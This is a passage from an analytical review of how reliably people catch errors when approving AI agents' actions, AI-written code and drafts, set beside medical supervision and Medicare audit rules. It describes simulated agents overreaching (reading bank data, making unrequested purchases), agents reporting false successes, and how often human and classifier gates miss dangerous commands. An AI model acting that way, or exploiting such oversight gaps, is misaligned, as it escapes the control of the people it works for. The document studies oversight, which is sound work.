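But Gaube and colleagues changed only the label, and real AI output differs from a resident's account in other ways. A resident who is unsure may hesitate, and the attending can ask what the patient's abdomen felt like. A drafted reply can sound just as confident when it is wrong, and it doesn't come from someone who has examined the patient.

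In the English breast screening records that Cooper and colleagues analysed, seeing a colleague's "normal" verdict had no visible effect on second readers. But in Taib's experiment, readers missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them. This difference may have more to do with the setting than with whether the verdict came from a colleague or an AI. A "normal" verdict is routine in screening, whereas the AI flagged 40 of Taib's 60 cases, so an unflagged case stood out.

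Another difference is that an attending usually knows more than the resident, and expertise seems to help people resist wrong AI advice. In both the Milan study and Dratsch's, the least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible. Among the pathologists estimating tumour cells, reliance on the AI fell with years of experience and rose with confidence in their AI-assisted answers. Junior lung pathologists gained more from AI than senior ones (12.5 percentage points against 4.4), but they gained by following an AI that was nearly always right.

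Software advice can also make experts perform worse. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of computer-aided detection, an older generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. It could point out cancers that the weaker readers missed, but the best readers were already finding many of the cancers it missed.

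## Experiments with people approving the work of AI agents

In the experiments with clinicians, software gave advice and the clinician decided what to do. An AI agent takes actions itself, and its user has to approve them, often in the middle of other work. Researchers have tested how well people check single commands, finished code, and answers that come with a record of the agent's steps.

### Approving one action at a time

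Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports by far the largest of these experiments. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

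Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated classifier, a program that decides whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead. It blocked 937 (89%).

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 it missed (5%). Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the catch rate only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. As with the paired readers of breast scans, the second reviewer did worse on the errors that the first had missed.

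Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer also assumes a decline, but its reviewer ends at 20%, which is higher than where these testers started.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. One command per tester is also too few to tell whether every tester had a one-in-seven chance of noticing it or whether one tester in seven read every prompt. An employer would need to improve the prompt in the first case and change the reviewers in the second.

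The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Someone who knows the files are disposable has little reason to fear a command that deletes them, so the testers might be more careful at work. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default for many customers. This makes the choice of planted commands important, though it is no reason to doubt the counts. The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If Anthropic drew the planted commands from those categories, the test suited the classifier well, but the announcement doesn't list the commands.

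A bigger gap is that Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for the testers or the classifier. The announcement says the classifier blocks something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, but not how many of those blocks were mistakes. The testers' 13.6% catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false rejection rate, because some of the catches could be luck. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3% of permission prompts, and if the testers refused at that rate regardless of danger, about 32 of their 143 catches were luck.

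Real prompts can also be harder to judge than a plainly dangerous command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. In its example, a request to run a Python set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The testers might catch a danger hidden this way even less often.

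### When overreach is common

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both kinds of mistake. In the study, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

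One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and only 5.9% of the necessary actions. One of the seven overreach items, a telephone call to the airport to confirm the flight, was debatable because many travellers would welcome it even if they hadn't asked for it. Thirty of the 34 people allowed it. Across the other six, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

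These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, for several possible reasons. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, so they had cause to be suspicious. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Supervising was also their only task, and it took 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per action. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most.

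For a second group, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions first. It approved eight of the necessary ones and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. This group blocked 54% of the overreach, so the shorter list did not make them noticeably better at spotting it. But even 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't test Turan's argument for filtering.

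A third group wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked only 40% of the overreach. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among the people who decided on every action.

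Oddly, people became more permissive after writing their own rules. Perhaps they felt that the rules already gave enough protection, but Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited extra people directly into the third group after the initial random assignment, which makes comparisons between that group and the others a little less reliable.

### Accepting finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had no fixed time limit and had more to examine than a single command. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automated checks in two, and passed those checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

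Participants resolved the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable results (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

In 65 of the 71 cases where a participant missed a defect, they had done at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but those checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 of these cases. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily expose it.

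Five participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant. In another four cases, the participant recognised the defect but couldn't fix it. These failures differ in kind from the one in Lijo's search model, where every minute of looking has the same chance of finding an error. A programmer who reruns the same uninformative example for ten minutes learns nothing after the first run.

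Participants seldom knew that they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence for 43 of the missed defects, and 34 of those ratings (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the defect. Ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 for caught defects and 3.5 for missed ones. An employer would therefore have learned very little by asking reviewers whether they were sure.

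Tasks in which participants found the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for those in which they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must be a result of finding the defect, since the programmer then has to repair the code and test it again. Nobody randomly gave some participants more time than others, so we can't separate this added work from any benefit of giving reviewers more time.

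More skilled programmers resolved more of the hidden defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so regularly handing work to an agent had apparently not taught people to check it better.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure by the agent made people more careful afterwards. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that people briefly check more carefully after a failure, and that a single success is enough to end this.

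That may be right, but the 11 cases came from only six people. Participants also caught about 40% of hidden defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the sequence. If the effect of a failure had worn off, detection should have returned to about 40%, not dropped to 9%. Much of the contrast may be due to chance or to those particular six people.

Feedback looks more promising. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, which is information the over-trusting reviewer in Lijo's model never gets. The resolution rate then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants did extra checks as often as before, but more of the checks concerned something that could be wrong, and participants interpreted the results better. There was no group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain.

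### Code that carries an AI label

Programmers say they are stricter with code written by AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing proposed code changes. Sixty-one per cent said they required more evidence when an AI had written the change. If they were still uncertain after a review, 44% said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19% for a human's.

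Experiments mostly find a smaller difference. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, according to a summary by Rahman and colleagues. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) tested reviewers on four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. The code author's stated seniority biased the ratings, but a statement that the author had used AI did not. However, in a laboratory study of 28 students by N. Tang and colleagues, those who knew that the code came from an AI put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better.

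The developers in Singh's experiment accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex. Aghion and Tirole's model likewise predicts that an uninformed superior will approve what they don't understand, although a cautious reviewer might be expected to refuse it.

One proposed remedy is to have people review something shorter than the code itself. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule, so a programmer could check the rule and let the computer check the program. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers could tell correct AI-written assertions from wrong ones. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an assertion, and half of the assertions were wrong.

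The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong assertions (the catch rate) and 74% of the correct ones, so the false rejection rate was 26%. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement. A rejection was still some evidence that an assertion was wrong, since programmers were nearly twice as likely to reject a wrong assertion as a correct one.

Some of the errors were subtle. One function had to report whether any two numbers in a list were closer together than a given threshold, but the AI's assertion skipped pairs of equal numbers, which are the closest possible. To notice this, a programmer has to think of a list with a repeated number, much as participants in the billing task had to think of a refund.

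Plain-English explanations did not help the programmers overall. Poor ones made them less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than no explanation did. The visual explanations that helped radiologists in the Milan mammography study pointed to a place in the image, whereas the programmers' explanations restated the assertion in words and could themselves be wrong.

### Reading a record of the agent's steps

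An agent that searches the web for an answer leaves no program to test, but it can show the user a record of its steps, with descriptions of each action and screenshots of the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

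In the first study, participants used an agent called Magentic-UI for several tasks at once, and 16 of 31 completed attempts at the set tasks ended in a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant read in the record that the agent had added three items to a shopping basket and believed it, although the browser showed two.

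The second study compared three shorter ways to present the record. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a "citation" design explained the answer with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions behind the answer. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The study used different questions for each design, so differences in question difficulty may explain some of the gap. The specification also took the longest to use.

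People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A well-delivered case presentation on a hospital ward can make a wrong conclusion seem reasonable in the same way. People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which drew the most attention to the sequence of steps.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

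| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The time saved is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero, and the interval for the rise in participants' confidence only just excludes zero. If both results hold up, the new display made people faster and more confident but no better at stopping errors.

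The false confidence may have come from the tick marks. Researchers prepared the new display by hand, but based it on the agent's own account of what it had done. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside that requirement. The links to screenshots made the raw data easier to reach, but a tick also gives people a reason not to check that data.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

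Some websites have designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 22 people on 16 tasks, each with one kind of manipulation. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on the other eight.

Participants watched a recording of Operator rather than controlling it directly. They could pause the recording, skip the task if they disagreed with what Operator was doing, or let it continue, which counted as approval. For most actions, this made them a "switch" in Baum and Laux's sense rather than a gate, since the work went ahead unless they objected.

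Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation both alone and when supervising, and in the remaining two, supervisors did worse. The largest improvement was for harmful default settings, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% avoided when supervising Operator. For pages that forced users to register, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. With about 11 people in each condition of each task, many of these differences could be due to chance.

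The study also compares people supervising Operator with people working alone, so it doesn't show how much the supervision added to what Operator would have done by itself. The researchers chose Operator because it avoided more manipulation than the five other agents they tried, and some of the benefit they credit to human oversight may be due to the agent.

Supervisors did help somewhat, often by ending the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending the task protects people even when they haven't identified the manipulation. The experiment counted it as a success, but in ordinary life it leaves the user without what they wanted to buy. A fair assessment would also need to count how often people stopped Operator on honest pages, which this study couldn't do because every task contained a manipulation.

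Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product Operator had picked and missed the alternatives, and 13 of the 22 said they had to guess at Operator's reasons. People reported no manipulative design in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. The difference is small, but it fits what participants said about following the agent's path and ignoring the rest of the page.

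### Comparing the three kinds of approval

The catch rates in these experiments range from 14% to 60%.

| | What people approved | Share of items that were wrong | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One command | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | One action in plain language | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with a hidden defect | 33%, plus 33% with a visible failure | 39% | – |
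| Kaufman and Murali | One assertion | 50% | 49% | 26% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new display | An answer with a record of steps | 50% | 54% | 0% |

By far the lowest catch rate comes from the one experiment in which errors were rare and approval interrupted other work. Both conditions are normal for people who use agents, so the other four rows probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in practice. The low rate is not evidence that reviewing a single action is harder than reviewing finished work, because Yan's participants also reviewed single actions and had the highest catch rate. None of these experiments varied only the share of wrong items, or only whether the reviewer had other work to do.

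None of the experiments in the table varied accountability either. Nobody stood to lose their own files or money by approving a mistake, and one of Dissanayake's participants said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve more effort. People who would have to repair the damage themselves might catch more mistakes.

The three kinds of approval also cover different dangers, so a good catch rate for one does not make the others unnecessary. An agent may read a file of passwords and then write faultless code, and a reviewer who sees only the code cannot tell that it read the file. A permission prompt might show that the agent is about to open the file, but not that its billing code will ignore refunds. A record of the agent's steps could in principle show either problem, if the record is accurate and someone reads it.

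Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily look closely at the actions they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest. Chance could easily explain that difference. These figures come from the developers' own reports, and people may overstate how carefully they review code.

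Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts, but most of the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who read diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

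## Usage records: what people approve, edit and reject

Software logs record each approval, edit and rejection during ordinary work, so they don't depend on what developers remember and are willing to admit, as survey answers do. But the logs rarely record whether the output was right.

### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. Anthropic thinks many users approve prompts by reflex and read plans more carefully.

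Plans may get more attention because there are fewer of them. They are also easier to judge, since users can compare a plan with what they wanted, while judging a command requires knowing what it will do. But plans may be unsatisfactory more often. A vague request allows many reasonable plans, and a user who wants to change one step may have to reject the whole plan.

This last explanation works even if users pay equal attention to plans and prompts. Suppose they catch 80% of unsatisfactory plans and 80% of unwanted commands, and never reject a good one. They would reject 39% of plans if 49% were unsatisfactory, and 3% of prompts if just under 4% of the commands were unwanted. Anthropic doesn't report how many plans or commands were actually wrong, so its figures fit any of these explanations. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers also suggests that prompts get little attention, but it didn't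 test plans.

An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts. If Anthropic measured both rates the same way, refusals have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions and the unchecked quarter stayed unchecked, users who caught every danger they were asked about would catch only 75% of the total. Some of the unchecked sessions may run on isolated machines, where a bad command does little damage.

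The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe, or they may be tired of approval prompts.

### Harm under manual and automatic approval

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions in May and June 2026 between users who approved actions themselves and users of auto mode, in which the classifier decides. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production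 database, which holds a running service's live data.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which did serious unrequested harm, and the pipeline flagged all 24. If it also flagged 976 harmless sessions in auto mode but only 357 in manual mode, the rates would be 2.4% for auto and 6.3% for manual, even though the two modes were equally dangerous.

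Users also chose between auto and manual mode themselves. Anthropic has advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept their most dangerous work in manual mode, much as attending physicians supervise most closely when they expect problems.

Manual sessions test users' own permission rules as well as their judgement. Those rules let some commands run without a prompt, so part of the harm in manual sessions may come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. Auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules.

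Using a model as the grader may also have favoured auto mode. If the grader and the classifier tend to miss similar harmful actions, the grader is most likely to miss the ones the classifier let through. Anthropic doesn't report checking the grades against human judgements.

Auto mode probably stops more dangerous actions than the typical user does, given the large gap in the tester experiment, but it is much less clear that it does better than a careful user. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had authorised, and it missed 17% of them. Employees had refused some of the 52 themselves. Anthropic called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. In ordinary use at the company, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

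### Edits to clinical notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The scribe's vendor could supply edit data for only 960 individual notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in these notes and left 143 of them (14.9%) unedited.

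The unedited notes may all have been fine. The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and had no concerns about 242 (68%). If the two samples are comparable, physicians could have signed far more drafts unchanged than they did, and they edited more than half of all notes even though nothing was wrong with them.

The ear, nose and throat specialists are an extreme example. They had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes with edit data. Much of this editing was probably stylistic. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians.

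Edit rates also give every word the same weight. One draft in the pilot wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Deleting a four-word statement from a 500-word note changes less than 1% of it, so a physician who corrected only the most dangerous error would have an edit rate close to zero.

Physicians found a potentially serious error in 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%). They were rating notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later, so this figure leaves out any errors they overlooked or had forgotten too much to recognize.

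Counting errors before and after the signature is more informative than counting edits. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* did this for notes that a professional transcriptionist had already corrected. By the time physicians had signed, errors had fallen from 128 to 53 (59%) in 83 office notes, but only from 195 to 163 (16%) in 75 discharge summaries. Medication errors in the summaries fell from 14 to 6, but the number of errors about diagnoses, symptoms and physical examinations did not change. These are net figures, so physicians may have corrected some errors and introduced others.

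A small pilot suggests that reviewers can edit little and still check everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. The software showed the relevant charts beside each section of text. The physicians estimated that they changed 8.3% of the content on average, close to the UC Davis figure. Zhang and colleagues report that the physicians still verified every draft in full, because they remained responsible for the patient.

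The physicians saw no clear saving in time, rating it 4.8 out of 10, where 5 meant the same as writing the report by hand. Accountability may have made them review carefully, but there was no comparison group with less responsibility. The researchers also didn't time the reviews or plant errors in the drafts, so nobody knows how many errors the full verification would have caught.

### Drafted messages that clinicians used or discarded

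Clinicians can also reject a draft by ignoring it and writing their own reply. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford. Clinicians used only 132 of the drafts (8%). These contained 36 errors, or 0.27 per draft, compared with 0.69 per draft in those clinicians discarded.

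If clinicians had picked 132 drafts at random, those drafts would have contained about 86 errors instead of 36. But clinicians may have avoided errors without noticing them, because simple questions probably produce better drafts and clinicians may also be more willing to use a draft for a simple question. Clinicians can also correct a draft before sending it, so an error in a draft they use may not reach the patient.

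The mix of errors is more worrying. Used drafts were less likely to leave the patient's question partly unanswered or greet the patient by the wrong name, which are easy mistakes to spot. They were slightly more likely to miss a need for more urgent care, an error much like the one in the drafted reply about the child with ketoacidosis, which most physicians in Biro and Ratwani's experiment passed. The increase is only about one percentage point, though, and may come from one or two drafts.

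An AI model labelled all these errors. A physician also labelled 100 of the drafts and agreed exactly with the model on only half. The physician found errors in 57 of the 100 and the model in 36, so the true error rates are probably higher.

### Reviews of AI-written code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which colleagues can discuss before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written.

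| Share of changes with | Early in the period | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. This is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of attention, as in Aghion and Tirole's model of the overloaded superior.

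*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. With that much more code and the same number of comments, the rate would have fallen to 35%. Reviewers may therefore be commenting as much as before, but on a smaller share of the code.

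Comments are an imperfect sign of checking, because a reviewer can run code without leaving one. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers ranked running the code higher among their uses of time when an AI had written it.

Review times are also hard to interpret. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for author, month and size. But that time includes waiting, so a change that sits in a queue all afternoon may be read for only a minute.

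Estimates of how much AI-written code gets no review vary widely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written changes on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a human reviewer for only 16%. The review rate seems to depend largely on the project. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, a person had reviewed 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on the AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, which don't necessarily involve evaluating the code.

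Unreviewed merges have also become less common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the agent-written changes merged on GitHub in mid-2025 had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human-written code. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

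Many of those reviews come from the person who gave the agent its task. In the average project, this person was the only human to examine 40% of the agent's merged changes, while the author was the only human in the discussion of 22% of human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the comparison depends on who counts as the author of the agent's changes. If the agent does, the person who assigned the task is an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common. If the agent is only a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and independent review has declined.

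People can review more changes while checking each one less thoroughly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall.

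Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That argument is weak, because a sensible reviewer in Lijo's search model spends less time checking when errors become rarer, and better code also leaves less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no direct measure of code quality and that the agents received updates while it ran.

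The decline in human review at He and colleagues' company brought no visible rise in defects. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught the defects that people would have found, or the missing human reviews may never have caught much. But a team reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so with fewer people reviewing, some defects may have gone unnoticed.

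## Rules, audits and court cases on signatures without review

Since the 1960s, Medicare has had trouble telling whether doctors reviewed care or only signed for it. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. It pays teaching hospitals for training residents, including part of the time attending physicians spend teaching, and pays attendings separately for the care they give patients themselves. GAO's *Medicare* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that if an attending bills for care that a resident gave alone, Medicare may pay twice for the same work. Medicare therefore needs evidence from the patient's chart that the attending took part.

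### What the attending must do and write

Under the current rule, in eCFR's *Part 415*, Medicare pays an attending physician for a service involving a resident only if the attending is present for its key portion. A surgeon must be there for all the critical parts of an operation and immediately available for the rest, but can usually miss the opening and closing of the incision. In an endoscopy, the attending must be present the whole time the instrument is inside the patient. *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), a billing manual update from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, adds that watching on a monitor in another room doesn't count. Video presence counts outside metropolitan areas. In metropolitan areas, according to CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary*, it counts from 2026 only if the patient, resident and attending are all in separate places.

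Medicare lets residents with more than six months' training see patients alone for simpler visits in some primary care clinics. The attending must go over the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment with the resident during or right after each visit, but doesn't have to see the patient, so the review can rely on the resident's account. In Gennis and Gennis's clinic, however, attendings often changed the diagnosis or treatment once they had seen the patient.

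The 2011 manual is stricter about scans. If a resident writes the interpretation, the attending must state that they personally reviewed both the image and the interpretation, and must either agree with the findings or edit them. Medicare doesn't pay if the attending only countersigns. Reviewing the image is suited to catching the kind of serious errors found in Nottingham, which were mostly findings missing from the residents' reports.

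Between them, Medicare's rules cover all four review conditions.

| Condition | Examples from Medicare's rules |
|---|---|
| Time | If the fee depends on time, only minutes with the attending present count |
| Raw data | The attending sees the patient or looks at the image |
| Caseload | At most four residents at once in the primary care exception, with no other duties; at most two overlapping operations |
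| Accountability | Large penalties for knowingly false claims |

None of these rules requires evidence that the attending stopped any of the resident's mistakes. They exist to decide who gets paid, and the attending's presence is enough for that.

The 2011 manual also listed entries that Medicare would refuse in notes on consultations and ward visits, such as a signature alone or a signature after "Agree with above", "Seen and agree", "Discussed with resident. Agree" or "Patient seen and evaluated". CMS explained that such notes did not show whether the attending had been present, evaluated the patient or had any involvement in the plan. It accepted a note in which the attending wrote "I saw and evaluated the patient" and agreed with the resident's findings and plan.

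The accepted wording takes barely longer to write than the refused wording, but it commits the signer to a factual claim that can be proved wrong, whereas the signature in Victoroff's satire could mean almost anything. An attending who signed under "Seen and agree" can later say that the resident saw the patient, but one who wrote "I saw the patient" while at home has made a false statement on which a government payment depends.

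### The audits of the 1990s

Attendings often failed to meet even this modest standard. In two earlier reviews, GAO found that 67% of claims in 1971 and 49% in 1986 did not adequately document the attending's presence.

In the 1990s, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services began auditing teaching hospitals. A typical audit covered 100 admissions from one year, involving 1,500 to 2,000 services by doctors, and checked whether the charts showed that the attending physician had performed each service or been present for it. The auditors rejected a countersignature alone because the attending might have read and signed the note later, as part of ordinary teaching. They accepted one if something else in the chart showed that the attending had been with the patient. They also looked for bills that charged for a more complex service than the doctor had provided.

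HHS OIG's *Status Report* says that a significant number of bills at the University of Pennsylvania had no documentation that an attending physician was present. The university settled in 1995 for about $30 million, two thirds of it damages, without admitting wrongdoing. By April 1998, Thomas Jefferson University had settled for $12 million, the University of Virginia for $8.6 million and the University of Pittsburgh for $17 million. Audits at Yale and Dartmouth ended without a payment. The auditors found $778 in billing errors at Dartmouth, which estimated that the ten-month audit cost it about $1.7 million.

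The settlements are poor evidence of how often attendings were absent. Under the False Claims Act, a hospital that knowingly submitted false claims owed three times the damages plus $5,000 to $10,000 per claim, and "knowingly" included reckless disregard for the truth. Pennsylvania told GAO that the Justice Department counted 1.4 million claims. If a court had found 2% of them false, the penalties alone could have reached $280 million, so a university could reasonably settle for $30 million even if it thought it had a good defence. The Justice Department also applied findings from one year of inpatient care to outpatients and to several unaudited years. GAO considered this acceptable in a negotiation but not statistically valid.

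GAO also thought that the inspector general had overstated the results in public. Officials had suggested that attendings billed for days when they were not at work, but GAO found no convincing evidence of this in the working papers for Pennsylvania and Jefferson. The papers showed missing notes, which may be a good reason to refuse payment, but an attending can examine a patient and forget to write it down.

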